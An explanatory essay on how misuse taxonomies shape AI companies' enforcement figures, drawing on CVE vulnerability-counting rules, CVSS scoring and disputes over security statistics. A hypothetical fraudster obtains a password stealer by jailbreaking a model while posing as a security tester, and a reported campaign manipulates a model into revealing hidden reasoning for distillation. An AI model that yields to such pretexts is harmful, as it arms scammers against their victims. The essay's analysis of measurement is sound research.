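# How misuse taxonomies shape what AI developers detect, count and report

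## From a harmful request to a published number

Companies that offer AI models to the public forbid some uses, such as writing malicious software or running scams. They look for customers who break the rules, close many of the accounts they find, and publish some enforcement figures. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, reported on its Transparency Hub web page that it banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026. It did not break the number down by type of misuse, so readers cannot tell how many accounts were banned for fraud and how many only for signing up from a country Anthropic does not serve.

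A misuse taxonomy is a set of categories, such as "fraud" and "malware", that a company sorts harmful uses of its AI system into, together with rules for applying them. The rules matter because many cases fit two categories. A fake bank website that installs a virus could be either fraud or malware, and without a rule, two employees will eventually classify the same website differently.

Security and safety teams also work with lists, scores and policies, which are easy to mistake for taxonomies. An enumeration, such as CVE, the public list of known software vulnerabilities, gives each item one name without sorting the items into classes. In *Sorting Things Out*, a study of classification systems, Bowker and Star (1999) make nearly the same distinction between a classification and a "nomenclature". Their example of a nomenclature is the street names of Paris, which honour thinkers, trees,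 battles and politicians and follow no single principle.

A severity score measures how bad a case is, not what kind of case it is. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gave each of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse a risk score from 0 to 100. On such a scale, a spy and a thief can get the same score. A usage policy is the set of rules that customers must follow, and companies often take their categories from it. A policy can safely forbid the same act under two headings, but a tally that uses those headings as categories may count the act twice.

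Bowker and Star define a classification system as a set of boxes into which people put things to get some kind of work done. Ideally, the sorting follows one consistent principle, no two boxes overlap and everything has a box. They had never found a working system that met all these conditions and doubted that one could exist. They also argue that every category "valorizes some point of view and silences another", which they regard as unavoidable and not bad in itself. For example, a company that sorts its cases by the attacker's technique can report in detail how criminals write malware, but may have nothing to report about who lost money because it had no category for that information.

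### What happens to one account

A hypothetical fraudster holds two accounts with the same AI company. He asks the model for a copy of a bank's login page, forty emails to lure the bank's customers to it, and a small program that steals saved passwords. The model refuses to write the program, so he gets it by posing as a security tester, a trick known as a jailbreak. Three hundred people lose money to the scam.

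The wording of the company's policy affects the case before anyone has looked at him. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, lists malware and social engineering (tricking people into giving access) under both computer networks and fraud. Jailbreaking and spreading malicious activity over several accounts come under a separate heading on abuse of the platform. His one evening's work therefore breaks rules under at least three headings, and someone will have to decide which of them describes the case. Harms that no rule names are more likely to go unreported. For some of these, Anthropic has a residual category, one that takes whatever fits nowhere else, which bans violating "any other applicable laws or regulations". A new kind of crime may stay in such a category for months, and outsiders won't see it until the company names it.

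Next, the company has to notice the misuse. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes two ways this happens, through proactive detection systems and user reports. Google says it limits abuse of Gemini with classifiers (programs that estimate whether a message is harmful), protections inside the model and account closures. The fraudster's forty emails look much like real bank mail, so a classifier may pass all of them and flag only the password stealer. The company would then see a malware case but miss the scam that the malware served. Automated systems also block some requests that break no rules. Anthropic warns that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", so a count of blocked requests can't be used as a count of violations.

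An investigator can recover some of what the classifier missed. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an inquiry into some AI-generated social media posts exposed a much larger operation, built around a supposed expert community in Israel and an index that ranked countries by "sovereignty". Such inquiries take time, and an investigator with a long queue might close the fraudster's first account and never find the second. Much of the evidence is also outside the company's view. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that people who abuse AI typically combine it with websites and social media accounts, and that some use several AI models. If the fraudster had written his emails with a competitor's model, each company would have only part of the evidence, and neither part would look serious on its own.

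Next, someone labels the activity. For each account, Guru and colleagues summarised the activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour. Anything missing from the summary can't be labelled. They also chose the 832 accounts because there was enough detail to map, so accounts with thin records were left out of the results. How much detail a label preserves depends on the scheme's granularity, meaning how finely it divides its subject. A coarse scheme would record the whole case as "fraud" and omit the malware. A finer scheme might record a fake login page, a lure email, a password stealer and a jailbreak, which is more informative, but two labellers could disagree about any of the four.

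The recorded reason for a ban may have little to do with the harm. Anthropic's policy, for example, forbids paying with a stolen card. If a scammer does this and it is easier to prove than the scam, a company might close the account as a payment violation and never record the scam. Anthropic also overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, and it is unclear from its page whether the 11.4 million bans it reports still include them.

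The company then chooses a unit of count, which is what one entry stands for. It could correctly count the invented case as one operation, two accounts, 42 harmful outputs or 300 victims.

A change of unit makes Anthropic's child-safety figures hard to compare over time. The company sends child sexual abuse material it detects to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports. For the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) gave a figure of 613 "pieces of content", all known material found by hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of images already on record. For the second half, Anthropic (2026) gave 5,005 pieces and mentioned classifiers as well. For the first half of 2026, the figure was 15,079 "reports". Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, 2,018 came from a classifier for new material, and 193 concerned other kinds of exploitation. The remaining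 254 were not in any listed group.

The new classifier explains little of the increase, since hash matches alone are about twenty times the 2025 figure. The unit also changed, from images to reports. If one report can contain several images, the number of images rose more steeply than the published figures did, but the page doesn't give enough information to calculate how much more.

The last step is publication. Many companies publish threat reports, which usually describe selected cases of misuse they found and stopped. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers two operations, which the company named "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines". An ordinary bank fraudster without government backing is unlikely to get a name or a chapter, and instead adds one or two to a total.

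### The same total over two years

Anthropic has published how many accounts it banned in each of four half-years, starting with 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Rules named as grounds for a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | Usage Policy |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | Usage Policy |
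| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | Usage Policy, terms of service, supported regions |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | Usage Policy, terms of service, supported regions |

Bans doubled between the first and second halves of 2025. Over the same period, Anthropic added violations of its terms of service and its rules on supported countries to its stated reasons for bans. It also changed its Usage Policy on cybersecurity and on agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) from September 15 (Anthropic, 2025), so the 1.45 million bans fall under two versions of the rules. These are the usual conditions for category drift, in which new rules or practices change what a category covers and so alter the figures without a change in behaviour. Nobody outside Anthropic can work out how much of the doubling is drift.

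The jump to 11.4 million is harder to explain because the stated grounds stayed the same. It could reflect more abuse, better detection, or a sweep against accounts that a few people had created in bulk. For every 100 appeals it received, Anthropic overturned about 3 bans in late 2025 and about 11 in early 2026. This suggests that the larger set of bans contained more mistakes, although the company may have become more lenient.

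ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, lists another restructuring of the policy for November 12, 2026. The current text forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward Anthropic's models, and any account the company closes for this will be counted in the same total as accounts closed for fraud.

Much older statistics have the same problem. Bowker and Star quote a British table of deaths for 1650 that attributes 31 deaths to wolves and nine to grief. By 1948 the international list of causes of death divided fatal animals into venomous and non-venomous and gave separate entries only to dogs and rats, so the statistics no longer showed which deaths were caused by wolves.

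### Four kinds of bias

Software security specialists were arguing over bad counts long before AI companies had counts to publish. Steve Christey worked on CVE, a list of software vulnerabilities run by the American non-profit MITRE, and Brian Martin worked on another vulnerability database, OSVDB. Both were tired of journalists and vendors using raw totals from such databases to declare one product safer than another. In *Buying Into the Bias*, a short paper for the Black Hat security conference, Christey and Martin (2013) trace a flaw from when a researcher picks a program to examine until a database lists it, and they name four biases that enter along the way.

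Selection bias concerns what people choose to study. A researcher who knows one programming language finds flaws in programs written in that language. Similarly, an AI company with a good malware detector but no detector for romance scams will find malware and may miss the scams.

Publication bias affects how many of their findings AI companies publish. A company might report one spy ring but not the thousand minor fraud cases it also found.

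Christey and Martin use the term "abstraction bias" for cases where, for example, one database gives ten flaws a single identifier and another gives each flaw its own. They consider it the most common source of trouble for analysts. In AI misuse, one company might similarly report a scam ring as one operation while another reports it as fifty accounts.

Measurement bias covers errors in analysing, verifying and cataloguing a case, such as when an investigator mistakes a student's security homework for an attack. Christey and Martin note that vague reports of software flaws often receive the worst possible severity score because the scorer lacks the information to score them accurately.

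The biases can combine to produce a trend out of very little. According to Christey and Martin, one researcher with a crude but effective method for finding a single type of flaw caused a spike in reports of that type in August 2008. Another prominent researcher, who had published many flaws in industrial control systems, began to keep his findings private to benefit his new business. Anyone who read only the totals would have thought software was getting worse in the first case and better in the second. A new classifier at an AI company can cause a similar spike in the misuse it detects. Guru and colleagues report that riskier accounts made up a growing share of their sample, but write that better detection may have contributed.

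### Misuse of AI and attacks on AI

A count can also go wrong when its categories mix misuse of AI, in which a person uses a model to harm somebody else, with attacks on AI, in which the target is the model or the system around it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes an attack on AI in which the operators manipulated a model into revealing its hidden reasoning, which could help them train a model of their own.

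*A double-edged bleeding edge*, by researchers at the security company Sophos, first divides its taxonomy into malicious use of AI and malicious targeting of AI. The researchers argue that a hypothetical headline reporting a 300% rise in AI-related incidents would mean nothing if the figure combined a phishing email written by a chatbot with a coding agent's installation of a software package containing hidden malicious code. The remedies also differ. Existing security products may catch many of the emails, while the malicious package is a problem of trust in suppliers.

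Many schemes merge misuse and security. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) has a single "Security and Misuse" category that covers model theft, ordinary network security and intentional harm. In *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025), the "Misuse" domain ranges from deepfakes and disinformation to prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a model will read. The meaning of "misuse" can also depend on context. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) uses the word in a safety context even for accidents, such as a well-meaning user relying on wrong medical advice, but in a security context only for deliberate exploitation.

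Companies also mix different kinds of misuse in their reporting. In one report, Google (2026) described both attackers using AI to develop malware and private companies trying to extract its models. Anthropic forbids unauthorised distillation in the same policy as terrorism and fraud, and does not list distillation separately in its total of banned accounts.

A company needs a rule for separating the two, because some people do both. The hypothetical fraudster attacked the model's safeguards in order to rob bank customers. A company could classify his case as an attack on safeguards or as fraud, or it could record each in its own field, which takes more work but loses less information. If a competitor had announced five million bans for the same six months for which Anthropic announced 11.4 million, a reader would need to know the categories, units and rules behind each number before concluding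 anything from the difference.

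## The CVE list and its rules for counting vulnerabilities

In January 1999, MITRE was building a database to combine reports from the security products that protected its network. These were scanners, which probe computers for known weaknesses, and intrusion detection systems, which watch for attacks in progress. Each product had its own list of vulnerabilities, and the lists did not match. *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) gives the example of the Network File System (NFS), which lets one computer use files stored on another.

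Mann and Christey asked how many NFS vulnerabilities existed, but they had no way to find out. The scanner CyberCop ran 13 checks for NFS problems, and its documentation referred to six advisories from CERT, an organisation that publishes security warnings. A search of X-Force, a database owned by the security company ISS, returned 20 NFS entries, while a similar search of another database, INFILSEC, returned four.

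The names didn't help people match descriptions of the same flaw either. One flaw from 1991 let attackers reach files by guessing the "handles" that NFS uses to identify them. Its name was "nfs-guess" in X-Force and "NFS file handle guessing check" in CyberCop. CERT had covered it, along with other flaws, in an advisory titled "SunOS NFS Jumbo and fsirand Patches". Someone had to read all three descriptions to find out that they covered the same flaw.

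The sources disagreed partly because they counted different things. CyberCop counted probes, and a scanner may probe for one flaw in several ways, while CERT counted warnings, which it issued only for serious or widespread problems. A buyer who picked the scanner with the longest list might have got one that checked for the same few flaws in many ways.

### Names first, categories later

Mann and Christey supported research into classifying vulnerabilities, but they did not want to wait for it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

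1. Security specialists have no agreed way to classify vulnerabilities.
2. Organisations need to compare and combine their tools now.
3. To compare two tools, an analyst has to know when both refer to the same flaw, but does not have to know what kind of flaw it is.
4. Specialists already know enough to list the flaws and tell them apart, even where they would classify them differently.

They concluded that the specialists should agree on a plain list of names and leave the categories for later.

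Mann and Christey took one precedent from chemistry. In 1787 Antoine Lavoisier and three colleagues listed the 33 elements then known. Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table, which arranged the elements in rows and columns, appeared only in 1869. Mann and Christey suggest that the earlier lists let chemists exchange results about the same substances, and that Mendeleev built on those exchanges. In their view, computer security in 1999 had no equivalent of the periodic table yet but could already produce a list.

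Their other precedent was the classification of bears. Zoologists once regarded the grizzly, the Kodiak bear, the brown bear and the California golden bear as different species, and later merged them into one, *Ursus arctos*. Mann and Christey expected that the first names for vulnerabilities would need similar corrections, but did not think this was a reason to put off naming them.

CVE's designers wanted each entry to hold only a unique name and a short description, because every further field would give people more to disagree about. They had learned this from trying to record which operating systems each flaw affected. Listing every version and patch was more work than anyone could do, and a choice of "Unix, Microsoft, Macintosh and Other" gave very little information, so they gave up on precision for the time being.

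A common list also saves work. Without one, analysts need a crosswalk (a table that translates one database's entries into another's) for every pair of databases they compare. For *n* databases, that is *n*(*n* − 1)/2 crosswalks, or 190 for 20 databases. With a shared list, each database needs only a crosswalk to that list, so 20 are enough.

Matching databases through a shared list loses some precision. Mann and Christey defined three relations between entries: one entry can equal another, subsume it (cover it and other things) or intersect it (share only some characteristics). If a CyberCop entry and an X-Force entry both equal the same name on the shared list, they equal each other, but if both only intersect that name, they may have nothing in common.

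Baker, Christey and colleagues (1999) report in *The Development of a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities and Exposures* that MITRE's draft list contained 663 vulnerabilities by late April 1999. They matched two unnamed security tools against it. Tool 1 had more entries than Tool 2 (340 against 320) but covered fewer of the 663 names on the draft (197 against 270). A hundred of Tool 1's entries matched nothing on the draft, so it may have been better at finding problems that MITRE had not yet listed. Nobody could easily have compared the tools this way before the list existed.

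The public list opened in September 1999 with 321 entries, according to the CVE Program's *History*. Its plainness annoyed some of its intended users. In a post to a security mailing list, *RE: The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures taxonomy*, Ted Doty of ISS quoted the developer Marcus Ranum, who was in no hurry to adopt CVE because his team would have had to add more than 500 entries to it (Doty, 1999). Doty himself complained that customers liked to sort their checks, for example to see every high-risk one that might affect a particular operating system, and that CVE had no structure for this, as quoted in a reply under the same title (Aylward, 1999). The thread's title described CVE as a taxonomy, although its makers had deliberately avoided creating one.

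Baker and colleagues conceded that leaving out categories "drastically reduces the direct utility" of the list, but wrote that it had also spared them many arguments. The decision seems to have worked, since 29 organisations had declared 43 products compatible with CVE by December 2000.

### Whether the argument carries over to AI misuse

Much of the argument fits AI misuse well, since AI companies and researchers have no agreed classification and readers already want to compare the companies' figures. The claim that specialists can tell the items apart before they classify them fits less well. It works for chemicals and software flaws because chemists in two laboratories can each obtain some sulphur and check that they mean the same substance, and anyone with a copy of the affected NFS software can test it for guessable file handles.

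A case of AI misuse usually has nothing comparable. If two companies had both banned the bank fraudster from the previous section, they would have to exchange information about their customers to discover that he was the same man. There is also less demand for a name, because a banned account mostly concerns the company that banned it, while thousands of organisations may run the same faulty program and need to discuss it.

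The number of cases is also a problem. Baker and colleagues found it impractical to list every insecure configuration separately, because there were dozens or hundreds of default accounts without passwords alone, and thousands of known network ports. Listing AI misuse case by case may be similarly impractical, given that Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in six months.

Malware is a closer test than chemistry or zoology because MITRE tried to apply the CVE idea to it. Antivirus companies had been giving the same virus different names, and during the outbreaks of spring 2004 network administrators could not tell whether their products protected them. Kuo and Beck (2005), in *The Common Malware Enumeration (CME) initiative*, describe a scheme that would give each threat a common number while letting the companies keep their own names. The scheme counted outbreaks rather than files, so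 Nimda, a worm that spread through emails, web pages and web servers, would get one number for all its components.

The scheme depended on members having the same malware sample. To get a number, a company had to submit a sample, and an automated system issued the number and passed the sample to the other members. The system then stopped issuing numbers automatically for two hours so that members could check whether further samples belonged to the same outbreak.

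The scheme did not last. According to MITRE's *Common Malware Enumeration (CME)* page, malware shifted in late 2006 from widespread outbreaks to more localised and targeted attacks, so the public had much less need for common identifiers. There may have been other reasons, since Kuo and Beck had warned that success would depend on whether antivirus companies were willing to take part. But MITRE's explanation makes sense, because a common number is of little use to anyone else if only one company's customers ever encounter a piece of malware.

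Some AI misuse resembles a malware outbreak, in that several companies may come across the same malicious file, fake website or jailbreak prompt. A common name would help them in those cases. OpenAI's names for influence operations, such as "Dark Clark", can serve the same purpose if other companies adopt them. Most banned accounts are more like targeted malware. To get comparable totals for those accounts, companies need to agree on categories from the start, because the categories are the only thing their figures could have in common.

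A shared list of categories would still lose precision in the way Mann and Christey described. Suppose one company counts "impersonation", another counts "investment scams", and both categories partly overlap with "fraud" on the shared list. A reader who compared the two counts as fraud figures might be comparing entirely different cases.

### When several bugs count as one vulnerability

Even CVE had to make some decisions about categories up front. Zoologists listing all the bears must first decide whether the Kodiak bear gets its own entry, and Mann and Christey similarly asked at what level of abstraction a vulnerability list should work. "Buffer overflow", an error in which a program takes in more data than it has set aside room for, seemed to them too general for an entry, and a single fault in a single piece of software seemed too specific. They hoped to copy a middle level from existing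 tools, which they thought already mostly agreed. This was optimistic, since some of the same tools had produced the NFS figures.

CVE's editors therefore needed rules for when to split a report into several identifiers and when to merge several bugs into one. MITRE's *CVE Content Decisions Overview* says that the editors revised the most common rules many times over a year and a half before settling them in early 2001. MITRE's *CVE Abstraction Content Decisions* (2005) sets out the mature version:

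- Bugs of different types get separate identifiers.
- Bugs of the same type get separate identifiers if one of them appears in some version of the program where the other does not.
- Bugs of the same type that affect the same versions share one identifier.
- If several products contain the same underlying code, the difference between the products is not by itself a reason to split.

The editors chose these rules partly because the rules can be applied when little information is available. Researchers vary widely in how much they reveal, and the editors did not want a detailed report to produce more identifiers than a vague one. One report on PHP-Nuke, a program for running websites, named 11 inputs through which an attacker could insert malicious script. Another, on the image library libtiff, mentioned only "multiple integer overflows". Each report received one identifier. MITRE admitted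 that the approach was "not optimal" from an academic perspective but found it repeatable, and new details were less likely to force a recount.

The rules could also give odd results. An attacker could crash versions of Apple's QuickTime streaming server before 4.1.3f by requesting a reserved device name such as "AUX", and versions before 4.1.3g by putting two dots before the name. CVE counted these as two vulnerabilities because the affected versions differed, yet under the same rules it counted 11 ways into PHP-Nuke as one.

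Missing facts also affected the count. Under the rules, analysts were to split two bugs if they knew the type of only one, but to treat the types as the same if they knew neither. MITRE acknowledged that deciding whether two bugs differ in type is a judgement call.

### One program, five bugs

An invented example in the 2005 document shows how much the count depends on the rule. A product consists of one program with five bugs across two versions. Some are buffer overflows, and others are SQL injections, in which an attacker inserts database commands into an input.

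| Bug | Version | Type | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 1.0 | Buffer overflow | X |
| V2 | 1.0 | Buffer overflow | Y |
| V3 | 1.0 | SQL injection | X |
| V4 | 2.0 | SQL injection | Y |
| V5 | 2.0 | Buffer overflow | Z |

MITRE lists six reasonable ways to group them, which give anything from one identifier to five.

| Rule | Groups | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| One per public report, if a single report covers all five | V1, V2, V3, V4, V5 | 1 |
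| By type | V1, V2, V5 / V3, V4 | 2 |
| By version | V1, V2, V3 / V4, V5 | 2 |
| By input | V1, V3 / V2, V4 / V5 | 3 |
| By type and version (CVE's rules) | V1, V2 / V3 / V4 / V5 | 4 |
| One per bug | V1 / V2 / V3 / V4 / V5 | 5 |

In the grouping by type, the original mistakenly gives the smaller group as V2 and V3, which counts V2 twice and omits V4. V2 is a buffer overflow and belongs with V1 and V5, so the smaller group must be V3 and V4, the two SQL injections. The total of two is correct.

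Applying CVE's rules to V1 through V5 gives a count of four. The rules first separate vulnerabilities by type, which splits the buffer overflows (V1, V2 and V5) from the SQL injections (V3 and V4). They then separate them by version, which splits V5 from V1 and V2, and V4 from V3. V1 and V2 count as one because they have the same type and affect the same version, even though they use different inputs.

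The other five groupings are also defensible. The same flaws can reasonably count as one vulnerability to a company that writes one security notice per patch and as five to a programmer who has five repairs to make. So two competing vendors' programs may be equally faulty even if one vendor reports a single vulnerability and the other reports five.

### From bug types to separate repairs

The dependence on type became a burden. HSSEDI's *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016), written for the US Department of Homeland Security, points out that people can define a type by its cause, its impact or the method of attack, and that security specialists had never agreed on one definition. The same disagreement had persuaded Mann and Christey to leave categories out of the list 17 years earlier, but the people counting its entries still needed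 them.

Ideas about vulnerability types had also changed. In CVE's early years, merging many buffer overflows into one entry seemed natural because the programmer had made a single conceptual mistake, never expecting overlong input. By 2016, specialists often saw a buffer overflow as the final effect of some unrelated coding error, so two overflows in the same program might have little to do with each other.

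HSSEDI proposed asking whether each bug was "independently fixable". A bug that a programmer could repair separately from the others would get its own identifier, but if it couldn't be, or if the answer was unclear, the bugs would share one. HSSEDI expected this to cut processing time by about 10 percent, since analysts would no longer have to establish each bug's exact type. Speed was a large part of the motive, because researchers were disclosing flaws faster than CVE could number them. CVE's own analysts already followed a rule of thumb that allowed five minutes to look for each missing piece of information.

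The proposal became the rule, and under MITRE's *CVE Counting Rules* (2018), bugs count separately if the vendor *could* fix them separately, whether or not it does. A vendor therefore can't reduce the count by putting five repairs into one patch. The glossary published alongside the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority Operational Rules* (2025) says a flaw passes the test if a developer can fix it without fixing other flaws.

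Today hundreds of numbering authorities, organisations permitted to assign CVE identifiers, apply this test. Many of them make the affected products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), version 4.2.0, which took effect on August 25, 2026, says that authorities "should" give separate identifiers to independently fixable vulnerabilities. This is a recommendation, but some related rules are mandatory. Products that are vulnerable because they contain the same faulty code must share one identifier, and so must two vulnerabilities that depend fully on each other.

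The rules advise an authority to assign one identifier if it can't tell whether two bugs are independently fixable, but several if it can't tell whether two products share the vulnerable code. Missing information can therefore lower or raise the count.

Flaws in shared standards are even harder to count. If there is no secure way to follow a standard, a single identifier covers all the affected products. Otherwise, each product that gets it wrong receives its own. *The CVE program's new rules* (2024), a blog post by the code-scanning company Semgrep, compares two flaws related to HTTP/2, a standard for web traffic. Rapid Reset got a single identifier, while CONTINUATION Flood got dozens, each for a different affected product. Yet according to Semgrep, neither flaw affected every use of the protocol, and no single fix removed either one. An analyst who ranked flaws by their number of CVE entries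 would conclude that CONTINUATION Flood was dozens of times as bad as Rapid Reset.

In ordinary cases, a programmer can usually say whether fixing one bug would leave another in place, so Semgrep seems too harsh in calling the definition of "independently fixable" too vague to be useful. But version 4.2.0 of the CVE rules leaves several decisions to the authorities' own judgement, including how to interpret that term, how many vulnerabilities there are, whether the evidence is sufficient, and whether an insecure default setting counts as a vulnerability. Two authorities could therefore follow every rule and still arrive at different totals for the same program.

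### The five bugs under the current rules

The 2005 example does not describe the program's code, so a recount requires some guesses. V1, V2 and V3 occur in version 1.0, and V4 and V5 occur in version 2.0. Under the 2018 rules, a difference in affected versions is a common sign that bugs are independently fixable, which is a good reason to keep the two versions' bugs separate.

In version 2.0, V4 and V5 need different fixes. Limiting the length of input Z would fix the buffer overflow but not the database query that uses Y. In version 1.0, V3 is separate from V1 and V2 for the same reason. V1 and V3 meet the test for separate vulnerabilities because a programmer could fix either one alone, though accepting only short numbers for their shared input, X, might fix both.

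V1 and V2 are difficult to count. The 2005 rules merged them because they had the same type and affected the same version, but neither fact is now enough to decide whether to merge them. If the program handles X and Y in separate places, a programmer can fix one without fixing the other, so each gets an identifier and the total is five. If both inputs pass through one faulty routine, an authority might count a single flaw that can be reached through either input, for a total of four. But the programmer could still block overlong input at X alone, so someone reading the 2018 wording literally might count five. An authority that has only a vague report should merge the two, which also gives four.

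The count will most likely rise from four to five even though the program has not changed. This is category drift, and it affects the real list because authorities must not apply rule changes to existing entries. The 11 vulnerable inputs in PHP-Nuke still count as one vulnerability, while a similar report today might produce as many as 11. Authorities may also merge or split individual entries when they learn more. After a merger, they mark the redundant entries as rejected but keep them on the list, so anyone counting entries has to exclude them.

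A patient analyst could correct for some of this, because CVE keeps its old rules online and its editors were supposed to name the separate problems in the description whenever they merged them. The PHP-Nuke entry lists all 11 inputs, so an outsider can split it again and see how the rule changed the count. Nobody outside Anthropic can do the same with its banned accounts, because the company publishes the total without the individual cases.

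## How vulnerability counts and severity scores were contested and gamed

Few people who quoted CVE totals corrected them for the counting rules. Every January, journalists used figures from the website CVE Details to name the previous year's most vulnerable product. Internet Explorer came first for 2014, Apple's OS X for 2015 and Google's Android for 2016. The security company Tripwire (2017) called such statistics "essentially meaningless" for comparing the security of products.

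Android ranked first partly because of how CVE Details matched flaws to products. The site counted flaws in Samsung's software for its Galaxy phones as Android flaws, although no other Android phone had them. But it listed some Linux kernel flaws only under Linux, even though attackers could exploit them on Android. Google also paid researchers for reports and published much of Android's code, which made flaws easier to find.

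The rankings of Internet Explorer and OS X failed for more general reasons. One was publication bias, which makes a company that discloses every flaw look worse than one that fixes flaws quietly. Another was that flaws in shared code were not always counted against every product that used it. Chrome and Apple's Safari browser both used a component called WebKit, but CVE Details often listed a WebKit flaw under Chrome alone because researchers had found it there. In one case, CVE Details left Safari out even though the CVE entry linked to Apple's own warning.

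Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), posted a similar ranking for the first half of 2026. According to Linuxiac's *Linux Tops 2026 CVE Charts, Greg KH Says That's a Good Thing* (2026), Linux led with 2,308 entries, followed by Google with 1,752. "n/a" was third with 1,308, ahead of Microsoft with 843. Kroah-Hartman argued that Linux's lead reflected responsible reporting.

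### The NSS Labs dispute

In 2013 the testing company NSS Labs published a ten-year review of vulnerabilities by Stefan Frei. He used the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), in which the standards agency NIST adds severity scores and product details to CVE entries. Frei counted 5,225 vulnerabilities for 2012 and concluded that a five-year decline had ended abruptly.

OSVDB, the database Brian Martin worked on, gave each flaw its own entry. Its staff objected that Frei had counted identifiers rather than flaws, when a single identifier could cover 66 flaws or more. By OSVDB's count, disclosures rose from 7,879 in 2009 to 8,835 in 2010, fell to 7,565 in 2011 and reached 8,919 in 2012, so there had been no five-year decline to end. Part of the gap between the two databases may have come from flaws that CVE missed altogether, rather than from different counting rules.

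Frei and OSVDB's staff also disagreed about severity. Frei reported that more than 90 percent of disclosed vulnerabilities were moderately or highly critical. In OSVDB, about 70 percent of entries had a score in that range, though the true share was probably higher because some entries had no score. Frei had also taken falling numbers from two programmes that buy flaws from researchers as a sign of a shift in the industry. OSVDB's staff pointed out that these programmes had supplied only 339 of the 7,565 flaws OSVDB recorded for 2011.

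Frei's critics called his basic method sound and did not accuse him of manipulating anything. He had treated a list designed to give flaws common names as a complete count of flaws.

### How a CVSS score is built

Severity scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of security response teams. In version 3.1, a scorer answers eight questions about a flaw. Four concern how hard the attack is: where the attacker has to be, whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, what access rights they need, and whether a victim has to do something, such as open a file. Three concern how badly the attack harms the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The last, called scope, is whether the harm can spread beyond the component with the flaw.

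Each answer has a fixed weight. If the harm stays within the component, the formula is:

- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)], where C, I and A are the weights for confidentiality, integrity and availability
- Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges × user interaction
- Base score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10 (a flaw with no impact scores 0)

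Suppose anyone on the internet can exploit a flaw without an account or a victim's help, and take over the system completely. Total loss has a weight of 0.56 in each of the three impact questions, so the impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87. The exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8.

If the scorer decides instead that the attack works only under unusual conditions, the weight for attack complexity drops from 0.77 to 0.44, exploitability falls to 2.22, and the score becomes 8.1. That one debatable answer moves the flaw from "critical" (9.0 and above) to "high" (7.0 to 8.9).

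The formula's precision is somewhat misleading. *Measuring vs. Modeling* (Geer and Roytman, 2013) quotes a message from a drafter of version 2 who was tuning the equation by trial and error. Two possible scores were too close together, so the drafter proposed to "adjust x.3 and x.7 to get a better separation". When the designers built the model, they had no data on which flaws attackers exploited.

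Version 4.0, released in 2023, replaced the formula with a table of scores based on experts' ranking of groups of similar flaws by severity. It also moved some of what used to count as attack complexity into a separate question about attack requirements. Separate ratings for harm to the vulnerable system and to other systems replaced scope. If the flaw in the example harms only the vulnerable system, it scores 9.3 with low attack complexity and 9.2 with high, so it is critical either way.

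Changes between versions of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) create category drift in any long series of severity figures. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset built from CVE records, uses a CVSS 4.0 score where there is one and falls back on 3.1 and then 3.0. As more organisations adopt version 4.0, some flaws will change severity bands only because the scoring version changed.

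### Identifiers as credentials

A wrong entry or score may be an honest mistake. Showing that somebody gamed the system requires evidence that they knew the entry or score was misleading and stood to gain from it.

Researchers can gain a reputation by reporting vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet. On August 25, 2023, he learned that an unknown person had obtained a CVE identifier for a bug that curl's developers had fixed in 2019. *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs* (Stenberg, 2023) explains that the bug affected an option that sets how many seconds curl waits before retrying a failed transfer. Curl converted the number to milliseconds, and an enormous number overflowed the available space, so a user who asked for a wait of about 585 million years would get a retry almost at once. Stenberg had told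 the original reporter in 2019 that this was a bug but not a security problem.

The NVD scored the bug 9.8. After Stenberg complained, the staff explained that the entry had contained very little information and that their policy in such cases was to assume the worst, to avoid understating a danger. They then lowered the score to 3.3, as he reports in *Bogus CVE follow-ups* (2023). Other people scored it differently.

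| Who assessed the bug | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| NVD, at first | 9.8 | Critical |
| Amazon Linux | 4.0 | Medium |
| NVD, after the complaint | 3.3 | Low |
| A reader of Stenberg's blog | 2.4 | Low |
| The curl project | None | Not a vulnerability |

The formula shows how the NVD's score fell by 6.5 points. Reducing the impact from a total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability to a slight loss of availability lowers the score to 5.3. Requiring the attacker to be on the same machine lowers it to 4.0, and requiring an account there lowers it to 3.3.

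Stenberg also asked MITRE to reject the entry. MITRE refused, saying the overflow was a real weakness that could cause a denial of service by making curl retry far more often than the user requested. According to curl's *Bogus report filed by anonymous*, MITRE marked the entry as disputed and recorded both views.

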